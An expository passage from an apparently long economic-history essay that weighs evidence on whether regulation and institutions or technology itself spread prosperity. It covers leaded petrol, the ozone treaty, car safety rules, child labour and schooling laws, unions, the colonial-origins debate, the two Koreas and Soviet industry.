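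The United States first ordered cuts in the lead content of petrol in 1973, 48 years after the conference. The manufacturer sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1976 by a single vote. A rule about other pollutants also helped. To meet it, most new cars from 1975 had catalytic converters, which lead destroys, so their drivers had to buy unleaded petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, closely following the fall in lead sold in petrol. Other sources of lead, such as solder in food cans, were also declining, so petrol may not explain the whole drop. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

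Buyers faced a collective action problem, since a driver who paid more for unleaded fuel in 1950 would still have breathed lead from everyone else's cars. But government delay also did great harm. The 1926 finding that there were no good grounds for a ban gave leaded fuel official protection for decades.

### The ozone layer

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which replaced poisonous gases in refrigerators and later served as propellants in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Many American consumers stopped buying the sprays before any law required it, and at least one large manufacturer dropped CFCs in 1975. The United States banned them in most sprays in 1978.

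CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans but not in refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed further limits and cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont supported international limits in 1986 and revived its research. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the first warning, and later strengthened it from a partial cut to a full phase-out. Countries had less reason to leave the cost to others because the treaty restricted trade with those that stayed out and, from 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

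DuPont's research budget suggests it is partly true that substitutes made the treaty possible and partly true that the treaty produced the substitutes. The company knew roughly where to look for substitutes, but it had little reason to develop chemicals that cost more than CFCs until it expected governments to restrict CFCs.

In their 2022 scientific assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep to the treaty. Recovery is slow because CFCs last for decades in the air. Enforcement has mattered too. In 2018 scientists reported new emissions of a banned CFC, others traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Researchers understand the chemistry of how CFCs affect ozone fairly well, so they can use it to estimate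 what would have happened without the treaty.

### Whether safer cars make drivers careless

Car travel in the United States became safer long before the federal government regulated car design. Deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, as roads, brakes and emergency care improved and drivers gained experience. The rate then rose slightly. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader accused carmakers of neglecting known safety features. Seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash already existed when Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards in 1966.

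In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new standards had saved no lives overall. Engineers calculated that without the required devices highway deaths would be 20 per cent higher. Peltzman objected that they had ignored how people behave, since a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to slow down, and many buyers would have chosen safer cars anyway. He used the years before regulation to predict what death rates would have been without it, and found that actual rates were no lower. His year-by-year figures suggested that fewer people inside cars had died but more pedestrians had.

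Peltzman was right to look for a change in behaviour, but his test was weak. He had only a few years of data after the law, when most cars on the road were still old, and he had to assume that earlier trends would have continued without it. In 1984, Robert Crandall and John Graham studied a longer period and found some offsetting behaviour but a much larger saving of lives.

Seat belt laws allow a better test, because states passed them at different times, starting in 1984. Belts had been standard equipment for years, yet only about 14 per cent of Americans wore them in 1983. By 1990, after most states had passed laws, about half did. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared states in a 2003 study and found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government assumed. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to others.

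In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that safety technology in cars saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The estimate includes lives saved by equipment that carmakers added voluntarily and by seat belts that people would have worn without a law, so the number saved by laws must be smaller.

### Laws that made little difference

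Clean water, unleaded petrol and the ozone treaty are famous partly because they succeeded. Anyone who judged regulation by such cases alone would overrate it, because they leave out the regulations that failed.

Anderson and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their work on American cities by testing whole programmes of public health measures, whether or not the measures had a good reputation. Apart from filtration, most did not visibly reduce deaths. Sewage treatment plants had no measurable effect, and neither did rules that limited bacteria in milk or required it to come from cows tested for tuberculosis. They also examined the campaign against tuberculosis in more than 500 towns and cities between 1900 and 1917. Opening a state sanatorium reduced deaths from the disease by nearly 4 per cent, and requiring doctors to report cases helped a little. Bans on spitting and on shared drinking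 cups, among other measures, had no clear effect. Deaths from tuberculosis fell from 194 per 100,000 Americans in 1900 to 71 in 1930, mostly for other reasons.

A poorly designed rule can also turn people against a good technology. Because of a federal rule, many 1974 cars wouldn't start until the people in front fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated the system, and that same year Congress banned the government from requiring it. The first state law requiring people to wear the belts already in their cars came ten years later.

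## Studies of child labour laws, schooling and unions

Laws can also affect who receives the income from new technology. *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* (Riso, 2026) repeats a common account that real wages lagged behind productivity for decades during the Industrial Revolution, until labour laws, education and social insurance spread the gains. FEE, an American free-market foundation, has published the opposite account, which credits people who invested in machinery, not legislators, with nearly ending child labour by making parents productive enough to support their families alone.

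Most countries passed these laws while they were getting richer, so the broad dates fit both accounts. A law may have caused a change or formalised one already under way. It may also have worked only because people could afford to obey it by then.

### Britain's Factory Acts

Children worked long before factories existed. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle cites Ivy Pinchbeck's argument that hours and conditions had been as bad in the older home industries. Parliament limited children's hours in cotton mills in 1819, but hardly anyone enforced the limit. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those under 13 to nine hours a day and created four inspector posts. An 1844 act cut the younger children's day to about six and a half hours, and the Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day.

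The economist Clark Nardinelli argued in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that mills would have employed fewer children even without the Acts. As incomes rose, fewer families needed a child's wage, and new machines required fewer child workers. He estimated that in 1835 children made up about 21 per cent of workers in water-powered mills but 14 per cent in steam-powered ones. Demand for child workers fell as steam replaced water power.

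Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, also finds that children's share of cotton factory jobs fell significantly before the laws took effect, but gives a different reason. Adults who had never worked in a factory were not very productive there, so the first mills mostly hired children. Once the industry had grown, owners could hire adults with factory experience.

In *Quotation of the Day*, the economist Don Boudreaux, writing as DBx (2024), argues that growth comes first and reform follows. He quotes Tuttle and Simone Wegge, who say that the number of working children peaked in the 1830s, before the first enforceable law in 1847. But Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes the 1833 act, with its inspectors, as arguably one of the first enforceable child labour laws in the world. If that is right, the number peaked at about the time enforcement began,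 and the dates don't support either side.

Children's share of the cotton workforce dropped sharply between 1835 and 1838, just after the inspectors started work, though it later rose again. Nardinelli notes that many children started work early in 1874 because a new act raised the minimum age but exempted those who already had jobs. So the laws affected who worked in the mills, at least for a time. But they covered few jobs outside textiles and mining before the 1860s, and by 1881 hardly any children under ten worked in any trade. Economic growth probably explains more of that wider decline than the Factory Acts do, although England also made school compulsory in 1880.

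In *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution* (2000), the historian Jane Humphries doubts that Nardinelli's model of sensible family choices suits early industrial Britain. Some of the first mill children were paupers whom parish officials had sent away as apprentices, so no parent had chosen the work for them. A law could matter a great deal to such children even if it barely changed the national number of child workers.

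### Moehling's three subtractions

American states passed their laws at different times, which makes a better test possible. According to the economic historian Robert Whaples, 24 states had a minimum age for manufacturing work by 1900, and 17 more had one by 1910. Between 1880 and 1930 the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an occupation fell by more than 75 per cent. *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (Moehling, 1999) used the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910 to estimate how much of the fall the age limits caused.

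A minimum age of 14 bans a 13-year-old from factory work but not a 14-year-old. Moehling therefore compared 13- and 14-year-olds in states with and without the limit, before and after it took effect. The figures below are invented to show the method.

| States | Fall in employment at 13 | Fall in employment at 14 | Extra fall at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a new minimum age of 14 | 8 points | 5 points | 3 points |
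| Without one | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |

The 8-point fall compares 13-year-olds before and after the law. Subtracting the fall among 14-year-olds leaves 3 points, and removes the effect of anything that changed for all young teenagers in those states, such as higher family incomes. But the rate for 13-year-olds also fell by 2 points relative to 14-year-olds in states without the law, perhaps because more children everywhere were finishing eighth grade. Subtracting those 2 points leaves an estimated effect of 1 point.

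Moehling found that the age limits had a small effect and concluded that they contributed little to the long decline in child labour. The comparison could have understated the effect if employers who feared prosecution also stopped hiring 14-year-olds, or overstated it if employers gave the 13-year-olds' jobs to 14-year-olds. The study also ends in 1910 and covers only limits on factory work, although many children worked on farms.

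### Larger effects after 1910

Manacorda (2003), in *Child Labor and the Labor Supply of Other Household Members*, studied children in the 1920 census, about 71 per cent of whom lived in states with a minimum working age of 14. In those states almost nobody under 14 had a job, and employment rose quickly from that age. Parents may have hidden younger children's illegal work from the census-taker, but that would not easily explain why teenagers just above the limit worked more than those of the same age in states with lower limits.

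By then states enforced the laws more strictly. Lingwall (2014), in *An Economic History of Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws*, points to the spread of birth certificates, which let inspectors check a child's age without relying on a parent's word. He also suggests that Moehling found no overall effect because the laws worked differently across regions.

Using complete census records from 1880 to 1930, Russo and Feigenbaum (2020) found in *Regulating Child Labor* that child labour and schooling laws greatly reduced child labour in cities, especially among children whose parents were immigrants or worked in manufacturing. The effects on rural children, both white and black, were mixed. *Were School Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective and for Whom?* (2009) found that state laws reduced child labour by only 2 to 4 per cent between 1900 and 1920. The laws probably sped up the decline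 in cities, but most of the national decline had other causes.

Bans in middle-income countries show a similar pattern. Brazil raised its minimum working age from 14 to 16 in 1998. *The Short- And Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban* (Emerson and Amorim, 2022) found no overall effect, but a significant fall in work among urban boys.

*Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance* (Kozhaya and Martínez Flores, 2025) studies a 2015 Mexican law that raised the minimum working age from 14 to 15 and increased the penalties for breaking it. The paper estimates that the law reduced employment by 1.2 percentage points (table *Effect of the Child Labor Ban*). A constitutional amendment the year before had no clear effect. This suggests that penalties matter, although the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

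A ban can also hurt other children in the same family. Manacorda found that when more of a family's children worked, each child was more likely to be at school, while the parents worked as much as before. Some children's wages were apparently paying for their siblings to study. Lingwall likewise found that when a law forced one child into school, the number of children in the family who attended rose by less than expected.

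### The race between education and technology

In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz give the best-known account of how schooling spread the gains from technology in the United States. New machines and offices increased the demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges increased the supply. The pay gap between educated and less educated workers narrowed when supply grew faster than demand and widened when it grew more slowly.

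By their figures, college graduates earned about 90 per cent more than high-school graduates in 1915, less than 40 per cent more in 1950, just under 50 per cent more in 1980 and about 80 per cent more in 2005.

A simple version of their model is:

growth in the pay gap = 0.59 × (growth in relative demand for graduates − growth in their relative supply)

The 0.59 comes from *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021), which estimated the relationship for 1940 to 2014 and got nearly the same result as Goldin and Katz. The supply of graduates relative to high-school workers grew by about 3.8 per cent a year from 1960 to 1980 and by 2 per cent a year from 1980 to 2005. If demand grew steadily by 3.5 per cent a year, the pay gap would shrink by about 0.2 per cent a year in the first period and grow by about 0.9 per cent a year in the second, which is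 close to what happened.

Economists can count graduates, but they infer demand for them from a smooth trend over time. Anything else that gradually widened the pay gap between graduates and other workers would therefore look like an effect of technology. The decline of unions may be one such cause. When Farber and colleagues added union membership to the equation, it also helped explain the gap, but the supply of graduates remained important.

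### Building schools and forcing children to attend

The proportion of American 18-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 9 per cent in 1910 to about 50 per cent in 1940. States tightened their attendance laws in the same period, but Goldin and Katz found in *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State* that the laws explain at most 5 per cent of the growth in high-school enrolment. They estimated this by comparing states that changed their laws at different times.

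Government still helped schooling spread, though far more by providing schools than by compelling attendance. Most of the new pupils went to free public schools, which local taxpayers had agreed to build and staff. Families wanted the education because it led to higher earnings. Goldin and Katz estimate that in 1915 each extra year of high school or college raised a young man's earnings by about 12 per cent.

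In *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, Lleras-Muney (2002) found that requiring one more year of school raised educational attainment by about 5 per cent among white children between 1915 and 1939, but had no effect among black children. Richer states tended to pass stricter laws, but Lleras-Muney found no sign that the laws merely followed changes already under way. The laws affected only the least educated, who would otherwise have left school earliest, and may have reduced educational inequality by as much as 15 per cent.

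In the South, black children gained more from new schools than from attendance laws. The businessman Julius Rosenwald started a programme that helped build thousands of schools for them, and Lingwall reports large gains in attendance and literacy. Government often worked against these children. North Carolina's constitution restricted unequal funding, but officials drew special tax districts that let white schools collect far more money.

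Clay, Lingwall and Stephens (2016), in *Laws, Educational Outcomes, and Returns to Schooling*, used the attendance laws to estimate how much an extra year of school raised pay. Comparing the pay of people with more and less schooling would mislead, because children from richer families stayed in school longer and had better prospects anyway. But men born a few years apart in the same state could face different school-leaving ages for reasons unrelated to their families. For example, if a stricter law raised average schooling by a tenth of a year and average pay by 0.7 per cent, a full year would raise pay by about 7 per cent.

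A study of the full 1940 census estimated that each year of schooling raised pay by 6 to 8 per cent for white men born between 1885 and 1912, with the largest gains for the lowest paid. Lingwall's earlier work with a 1 per cent sample gave figures of 13 to 18 per cent, so the larger dataset roughly halved the estimate. The method assumes that child labour and schooling laws affected pay only by keeping children in school longer. If states also improved their schools at the same time, the true figure is lower.

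### Unions and American inequality

American union membership and income inequality have moved in opposite directions for a century, but until recently economists had little data for studying why. The government's main household survey first included a question about union membership in 1973, when unions were already shrinking.

Farber and colleagues filled the gap with old opinion polls. Gallup, a polling company, had often asked people since 1937 whether anyone in their household belonged to a union. The researchers combined more than 500 surveys, covering about 980,000 people. The early polls included too many well-off people, because Gallup wanted to predict elections and its interviewers preferred pleasant neighbourhoods. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. They also checked that the average age of men in the polls rose during the Second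 World War, when millions of young men were overseas, and found that it rose by nearly three years.

Union households had incomes 10 to 20 per cent higher than similar households without a union member, and the gap was larger for less educated and non-white families. From the 1940s to the 1960s, unions recruited heavily from these groups, so they raised pay where it was lowest. Farber and colleagues estimated what incomes would have been without unions by giving extra weight to non-union households that resembled union ones. By this estimate, unions account for about a quarter of the fall in household inequality from 1936 to 1968, and their decline accounts for about a tenth of the rise from 1968 to 2014. The study's other methods give estimates of 14 to 35 per cent for the fall and 12 to 21 per cent for the rise.

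These estimates could mislead if workers joined unions in places where inequality was already falling. To test this, the researchers used two federal policies. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave private-sector workers a protected right to organise, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1937. During the Second World War, the National War Labor Board promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. Both policies affected some states much more than others, largely because of the industries those states already had.

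Union membership rose more and inequality fell more in states where the policies had more effect. An increase of 10 percentage points in membership reduced the income share of the richest tenth by about 6 points and raised the labour share by about 3. The same states received most of the defence contracts during the Korean War, but the government did not then require contractors to accept unions. Those contracts had no visible effect on membership or inequality, which suggests that the earlier effect came from the union policy rather than military spending.

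Strikes had also been more common in these states since at least 1914, but most had failed. Union membership grew quickly only when the federal government supported it, so the law seems to have caused the change. But the comparison covers just 47 states during the New Deal and a world war, when much else was changing. The estimated effect of the Wagner Act alone on the income share of the richest tenth could be zero. Farber and colleagues advise "extreme caution" in applying the results to other periods.

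### What unions cost

Farber and colleagues found no sign that states with more union members grew more slowly, as they should have if unions discouraged investment. Their estimates rule out even a small negative effect on state incomes. But comparing states would miss losses that spread across the whole country, such as less spending on research.

Studies of individual firms do link unions to lower share values and investment. In 2012 David Lee and Alexandre Mas reported that when workers voted to form a union, the value of their company's shares eventually fell by about 10 per cent. Barry Hirsch has found that unionised American firms invest less in equipment and research than similar firms without unions. An owner who expects to share the profits of a new machine with the workforce has less reason to buy it.

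DiNardo and Lee (2004) compared workplaces where a union had narrowly won a vote with those where it had narrowly lost. Between 1984 and 2001, winning had little effect on whether the business survived, how many people it employed or what it paid them. So by then, a new union may often have been too weak to do much harm or good.

Unions can also hurt workers who don't belong to them. If higher pay leads unionised firms to hire fewer people, the workers they don't hire compete for jobs elsewhere and push wages down there. But employers without unions may raise pay to keep unions out.

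In an interview with Kathryn Zickuhr, *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, Acemoglu concedes that unions sometimes block new technology. He says the best examples of unions helping to introduce it come from the Nordic countries and Germany. He also cites the dockworkers' union on the American west coast, which accepted shipping containers and bargained over how to reorganise the work. He says this led to more jobs and higher pay in the early years, though container ports later needed far fewer workers for each tonne of cargo.

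### How growth makes reform affordable

The economists Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van showed in 1998 why a ban on child labour can succeed in one economy and do harm in a poorer one. Suppose a family needs $10 a week, but adults earn only $8 while children compete for the same jobs, so the children have to work. If a law removes every child from the labour market, employers must compete for adults, whose pay might rise to $11. Families then no longer need a child's wage, and the law needs little enforcement.

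In a poorer economy, the same ban might raise adult pay from $5 to only $7. Families would be $3 short of the $10 they need, so they would have to break the law or go hungry. Better technology can turn this economy into the richer one, but that won't necessarily end child labour at once. When adults earn $8, children still work until the ban stops them. If adults could earn $15 without a ban, few children would work and a ban would have little effect.

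In the middle case, technology and the law are complements, so each achieves more when the other is present. This makes it hard to divide the credit between them. Suppose that 40 per cent of children work, and that a law alone would reduce this to 38 per cent, growth alone to 30 per cent, and both together to 20 per cent. The law lowers the rate by 2 percentage points if it comes before the growth and by 10 if it comes after. Two careful studies of the same law at different stages of growth could therefore find very different effects.

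Schooling and unions also depended on growth. A town could pay for a high school more easily when parents could do without their teenagers' wages, and the pupils later earned more because employers in new industries wanted educated workers. In the 1930s, unions won contracts from companies such as General Motors and US Steel, whose mass production created large profits to bargain over. Riso herself writes that labour laws and social insurance emerged because of industrialisation.

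Germany's compulsory health insurance of 1884 is an example of a reform that made new knowledge more useful. Stefan Bauernschuster, Anastasia Driva and Erik Hornung (2020) compared death rates in Prussia among manual workers, who gained the insurance, with those among public servants, who mostly did not. Death rates fell more among the workers, mainly because fewer died of infectious diseases, even though doctors had few drugs that could cure these diseases. The researchers think insurance doctors taught families what scientists had recently discovered about hygiene.

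A country can grow rich enough to afford a reform and still not adopt it. Most Southern states still had no minimum age for factory work in 1900, and Southern employers fought minimum-age laws for years afterwards. Congress restricted child labour in 1916 and again in 1919, but the Supreme Court struck down both laws. Congress passed a lasting federal limit only in 1938, when few American children still worked in factories.

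## Comparisons between countries with different institutions

Almost every country has mobile phones, diesel engines and antibiotics, and anyone may copy most older technologies because the patents have expired. Yet the richest fifth of countries are about 30 times as rich as the poorest fifth, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They provided an explanation for why some countries are rich* (2024). Poor countries have grown richer but haven't caught up. If technology spread its benefits by itself, the gap should have narrowed more than it has.

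Institutions differ far more between countries than between two American states, so their effects should be larger and easier to notice. But countries also differ in climate, schooling and history, which makes it harder to tell what caused what.

### When technologies arrive and how much people use them

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries since 1820. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster. They estimated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

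Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) separated when a technology arrives in a country from how heavily people use it. Suppose a rich country gets its first tractors in 1910 and a poor one in 1950. Forty years later, in 1950, the rich country has 50 tractors per 1,000 farm workers. The poor country has only five in 1990, also 40 years after its first tractors. It would still be behind if both countries had started in the same year.

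Over the past two centuries, the delay before new technologies reached poor countries shrank towards the delay in rich ones, but the gap in how widely they were used grew. In Comin and Mestieri's model, these two changes account for 80 per cent of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. The faster arrival fits the view that technology improves lives by itself, since traders and imitators did much to spread it. The gap in use fits that view less well, though poverty is partly a cause of low use as well as a result, because poor farmers can't afford tractors.

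In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009), Comin and Hobijn also tested whether institutions slow adoption, using data on 20 technologies in 23 countries. A railway company has a reason to lobby against lorries, but few firms have a reason to oppose a technology that replaces nothing. They found that political institutions affected adoption more when the new technology competed with an old one, and concluded that lobbies are an important barrier to adoption. This supports the institutional view, but the institutions that help here are those that stop governments from protecting established firms, and Thierer would also favour such institutions.

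### Using settler deaths to estimate the effect of institutions

Countries with better institutions are richer, but this alone doesn't show that institutions made them rich. Rich countries can afford better courts, and analysts who score institutions may give higher marks to countries they know are rich.

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson looked for something that had shaped institutions long ago but had no other effect on incomes today, and chose the death rate of Europeans in the colonies. Many Europeans settled where they could live safely, and they demanded courts, property rights and elections like those at home. Few stayed in places where malaria and yellow fever killed them, and there colonial powers built "extractive" institutions that moved wealth to a small elite. British officials, for example, considered sending convicts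 to an island in the Gambia River, but decided that too many would die and chose Australia instead. Both kinds of institutions tended to outlast independence.

The study covers 64 former colonies. It measures institutions by a score from 0 to 10 for how safe investments were from government seizure between 1985 and 1995. It first uses settler mortality to predict each country's score, then compares incomes with the predicted scores, which a recent boom or an analyst's opinion can't affect.

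With a single stand-in such as mortality, the calculation amounts to dividing one slope by another:

effect of institutions = (change in log income per unit of log mortality) ÷ (change in score per unit of log mortality)

When log mortality rises by one unit (about 2.7 times as many deaths), the institutions score falls by 0.61 points. According to figures in Johnson's *Nobel Lecture* (2025), log income in 1995 falls by 0.57 for the same rise in mortality. If mortality affects income only through institutions, the lower score must explain the whole fall in income. Each point of the score then raises log income by about 0.93 (0.57 ÷ 0.61), close to the published estimate of 0.94.

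The estimated effect is large. Chile scored 7.8 and Nigeria 5.6, and Chile was about 12 times as rich as Nigeria. The estimate implies that with Chile's institutions, Nigeria would eventually be seven or eight times as rich as it was. Acemoglu and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because measurement error may account for part of the difference in scores. Leaving out African countries lowers the estimate to 0.58, which implies that Nigeria would become only about 3.6 times as rich.

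The method fails if the diseases that killed settlers also make countries poor today. The three economists answer that local adults had usually acquired immunity. In Bengal and Madras, 11 to 13 of every 1,000 local troops serving with the British army died each year, compared with 70 to 170 of every 1,000 British troops. The local troops' death rate was slightly lower than that of British troops in Britain. But malaria still kills many young children, so the argument is stronger for adult workers than for whole families.

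Climate alone can't easily explain why relative incomes changed after colonisation. A larger share of people lived in towns in Aztec Mexico than in the land that became Canada and the United States, yet Mexico is now poorer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that this reversal happened mainly around the Industrial Revolution, when the ability to use new machines began to matter more.

Johnson uses railways to show how institutions can change the effects of a technology. In the decades after the Civil War, Americans laid 150,000 miles of track, which created a national market. In India, British officials used railways to move troops against unrest, and at key moments in the famines of the 1870s and 1940s they declined to send food by rail. But in *Railroads of the Raj* (2018), the economist Dave Donaldson found that even under colonial rule, a railway's arrival raised real farm income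 in an Indian district by about 16 per cent. India still remained far poorer than the United States.

### How reliable the mortality figures are

The estimate depends on death rates from sparse historical records. Albouy (2012), in a comment also called *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries were assigned rates from other countries. For example, the rates for seven countries, including Angola and Uganda, came from French expeditions in western Mali. The rates for 16 Latin American countries were based on the deaths of 19 bishops and multiplied by 4.25 to make them comparable with soldiers' death rates.

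The study also mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who died of disease more often because they had worse food, water and shelter. Albouy found that the study used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor. This would make these countries look deadlier than they were and create part of the link between mortality and institutions.

The table shows how his corrections change the slope between log mortality and the institutions score. The number in brackets is the standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A slope smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

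| Data used | Slope | Slope after allowing for latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, 64 countries | −0.61 (0.17) | −0.52 (0.19) |
| Without borrowed rates, 28 countries | −0.59 (0.19) | −0.42 (0.22) |
| Allowing for campaign and labourer rates, 64 countries | −0.45 (0.18) | −0.39 (0.20) |
| Both corrections, 28 countries | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.21 (0.25) |
| Both corrections and newer data, 34 countries | −0.41 (0.20) | −0.30 (0.21) |

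A weak slope matters because the method divides by it. Dividing by a number that might be zero can give almost any answer.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60 per cent of their sample even though good information existed for many of those places. They also said that the distinction between campaigns and barracks meant little because most campaigns involved marching rather than fighting. In Albouy's sample of 28 countries, much of the weakness in the link came from Gambia, which had a recorded death rate of 1,470 per 1,000, a figure that was possible because armies replaced the dead. Removing Gambia, or capping every rate at 250 per 1,000, restored the link.

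Capping the death rates is sensible, since few settlers would have cared whether their risk of dying was 25 or 60 per cent. But a result is fragile if it depends on how researchers treat one country out of 28. The records support a link between settler deaths and later institutions better than they support any exact figure for its size.

### Whether education came first

Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) raised a different objection in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* European settlers brought their skills and built schools as well as courts, so a low death rate among settlers might have made a country rich through education. Glaeser and colleagues argue that education is a more basic source of growth than political institutions, and that poor countries often escape poverty under dictators who choose good policies, with better institutions coming later.

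They also argue that the usual scores don't measure institutions. If a dictator chooses to respect property, investors are safe and the score is high, even though no court or parliament could stop him from changing his mind. The score may therefore measure a good policy rather than a lasting limit on his power.

Acemoglu and Robinson answered the argument about education in a 2014 article with Francisco Gallego. Comparisons between countries had seemed to show that each extra year of schooling raised national income by 25 to 35 per cent, far more than the 6 to 10 per cent usually found in studies of individual pay. They suspected that the larger estimates included the effect of institutions. When they used the historical activity of Protestant missionaries to predict schooling, its estimated effect fell to roughly the size found in pay studies, while the effect of institutions remained large.

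This is a good reply to the claim that schooling explains everything, but it assumes that missionaries affected incomes only through schools. Settlers also brought farming methods, trade links and knowledge of machines. In 2010 Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong found that the technologies a population's ancestors used in 1500 help predict its income today. Low settler mortality may therefore have brought several advantages, and the colonial study can't fully separate them.

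### The Nobel Prize and newer analyses

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson received the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity". The prize also recognised their theory that harmful institutions last because the ruling elite and the public can't trust each other to keep a deal, even one that might benefit both. The elite may promise reform to calm a revolt, but the public knows the elite can break that promise once the danger passes. The elite, in turn, doubts that a new democracy would compensate it for giving up power.

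Economists still disagree about the evidence. Buchner, Rose and colleagues surveyed 352 experts in spring 2024, before the prize, for *Seeking Scientific Consensus* (2026). After reading neutral summaries, 51 per cent leaned towards Albouy, 38 per cent towards the original study and 11 per cent towards neither. But the experts strongly agreed that institutions matter for development. Only about a tenth of the scholars invited because of their publications took part, and critics may have been more likely to answer.

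In his lecture, Johnson repeated the analysis with incomes from 2023. With the original mortality figures, the slope between mortality and income was −0.61, compared with −0.57 for 1995. When he capped mortality at 250 per 1,000, the estimated effect of institutions was also about the same for both years. This shows that former colonies have kept much the same income ranking. It adds little to the case for institutions, because any cause that lasted from 1995 to 2023 would give the same result. Johnson estimates that institutions explain 50 to 70 per cent of the variation in income, while the working paper by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000) put the figure at about three-quarters.

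Statisticians have also used the data to try out new methods. *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) allowed the relationship between institutions and income to be curved, but found it nearly straight, with a slope close to the original estimate. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) tested whether settler mortality affected income other than through institutions and found no evidence that it did, though a test on about 60 countries may miss a real problem. Neither method can correct a death rate taken from the wrong country.

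Other researchers have predicted institutions from the share of people who speak English or another major European language. *Inference After Model Refutation* (2026) proposes a method for checking whether a conclusion holds when experts disagree about which of these predictors to trust. The method can't help if all of them are invalid, which is possible because all three are related to European settlement.

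### North and South Korea

North and South Korea can be compared without relying on colonial death rates. When Japanese rule ended in 1945, the two halves of the country shared a language and history and had similar incomes. The North adopted central planning under a dictatorship that allowed hardly any private business. The South kept private firms, and its income per person rose from less than 10 per cent of the American level in 1960 to more than 70 per cent today. By Johnson's account, income in the North hasn't grown for decades.

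Neither climate nor ancient culture can explain this difference, and it is too large to come from small errors in the data. But the two governments differed in almost everything, including trade, foreign aid, military spending and, later, sanctions. The comparison shows that those factors mattered in combination, but not which of them mattered.

Democracy can't have started South Korea's growth, because the country grew quickly under military rulers in the 1960s and 1970s and only held free presidential elections again in 1987. This fits with NBER's *Democracy, Dictators, and Growth*, which argues that East Asia succeeded because its dictators favoured growth, not because their power was limited. But North Korea had a dictator too, so a system that depends on the ruler's choices can do very well or very badly. That is one reason to want limits on rulers, even if some countries have grown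 without them.

South Korea's government also redistributed farmland around 1950 and greatly expanded schooling, which left farmers and workers better placed to gain from industry than property rights alone would have.

### Soviet industry and Soviet consumers

The Soviet Union had powerful public institutions and excellent engineers. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first person into space in 1961. From 1928, the state forced farmers into collectives and took grain to support industry. These policies helped cause a famine that killed more than five million people in 1932 and 1933.

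Soviet planning produced growth for a time. Robert Allen argues in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that until about 1970 the Soviet economy grew faster than those of most countries that had been similarly poor in the 1920s. But consumers waited years for cars and flats and queued for ordinary goods. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had about one car for every twenty people, while the United States had more than one for every two.

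Joseph Berliner explained part of the problem in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976). Suppose a manager earns a bonus only if his factory makes 1,000 machines a year. Installing better equipment would stop production for a month, so he would miss the target and lose the bonus. If output then rose to 1,200, planners would raise the next target to match, and he would keep little of the gain. In a competitive market, by contrast, the first cloth mill to install a better machine earns extra profit until its rivals copy it.

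Soviet engineers were among the first to cast steel in a continuous strand, which wastes less metal and energy than pouring it into separate moulds. But by the late 1980s, Soviet steelworks cast less than a fifth of their steel this way, while Japanese steelworks cast more than nine-tenths.

The Soviet case is strong evidence that state direction of technology doesn't guarantee broad benefits. It doesn't show that technology would have improved lives more without institutions, because Soviet consumers lacked institutions such as competing firms, free newspapers and independent unions that could have made producers and officials respond to their complaints.

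### Why health improved faster than income

National income is also a poor guide to how long people live. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person for the 1900s, 1930s and 1960s. In each period, life expectancy rose steeply with income among poor countries and levelled off among rich ones, a pattern now called the Preston curve.

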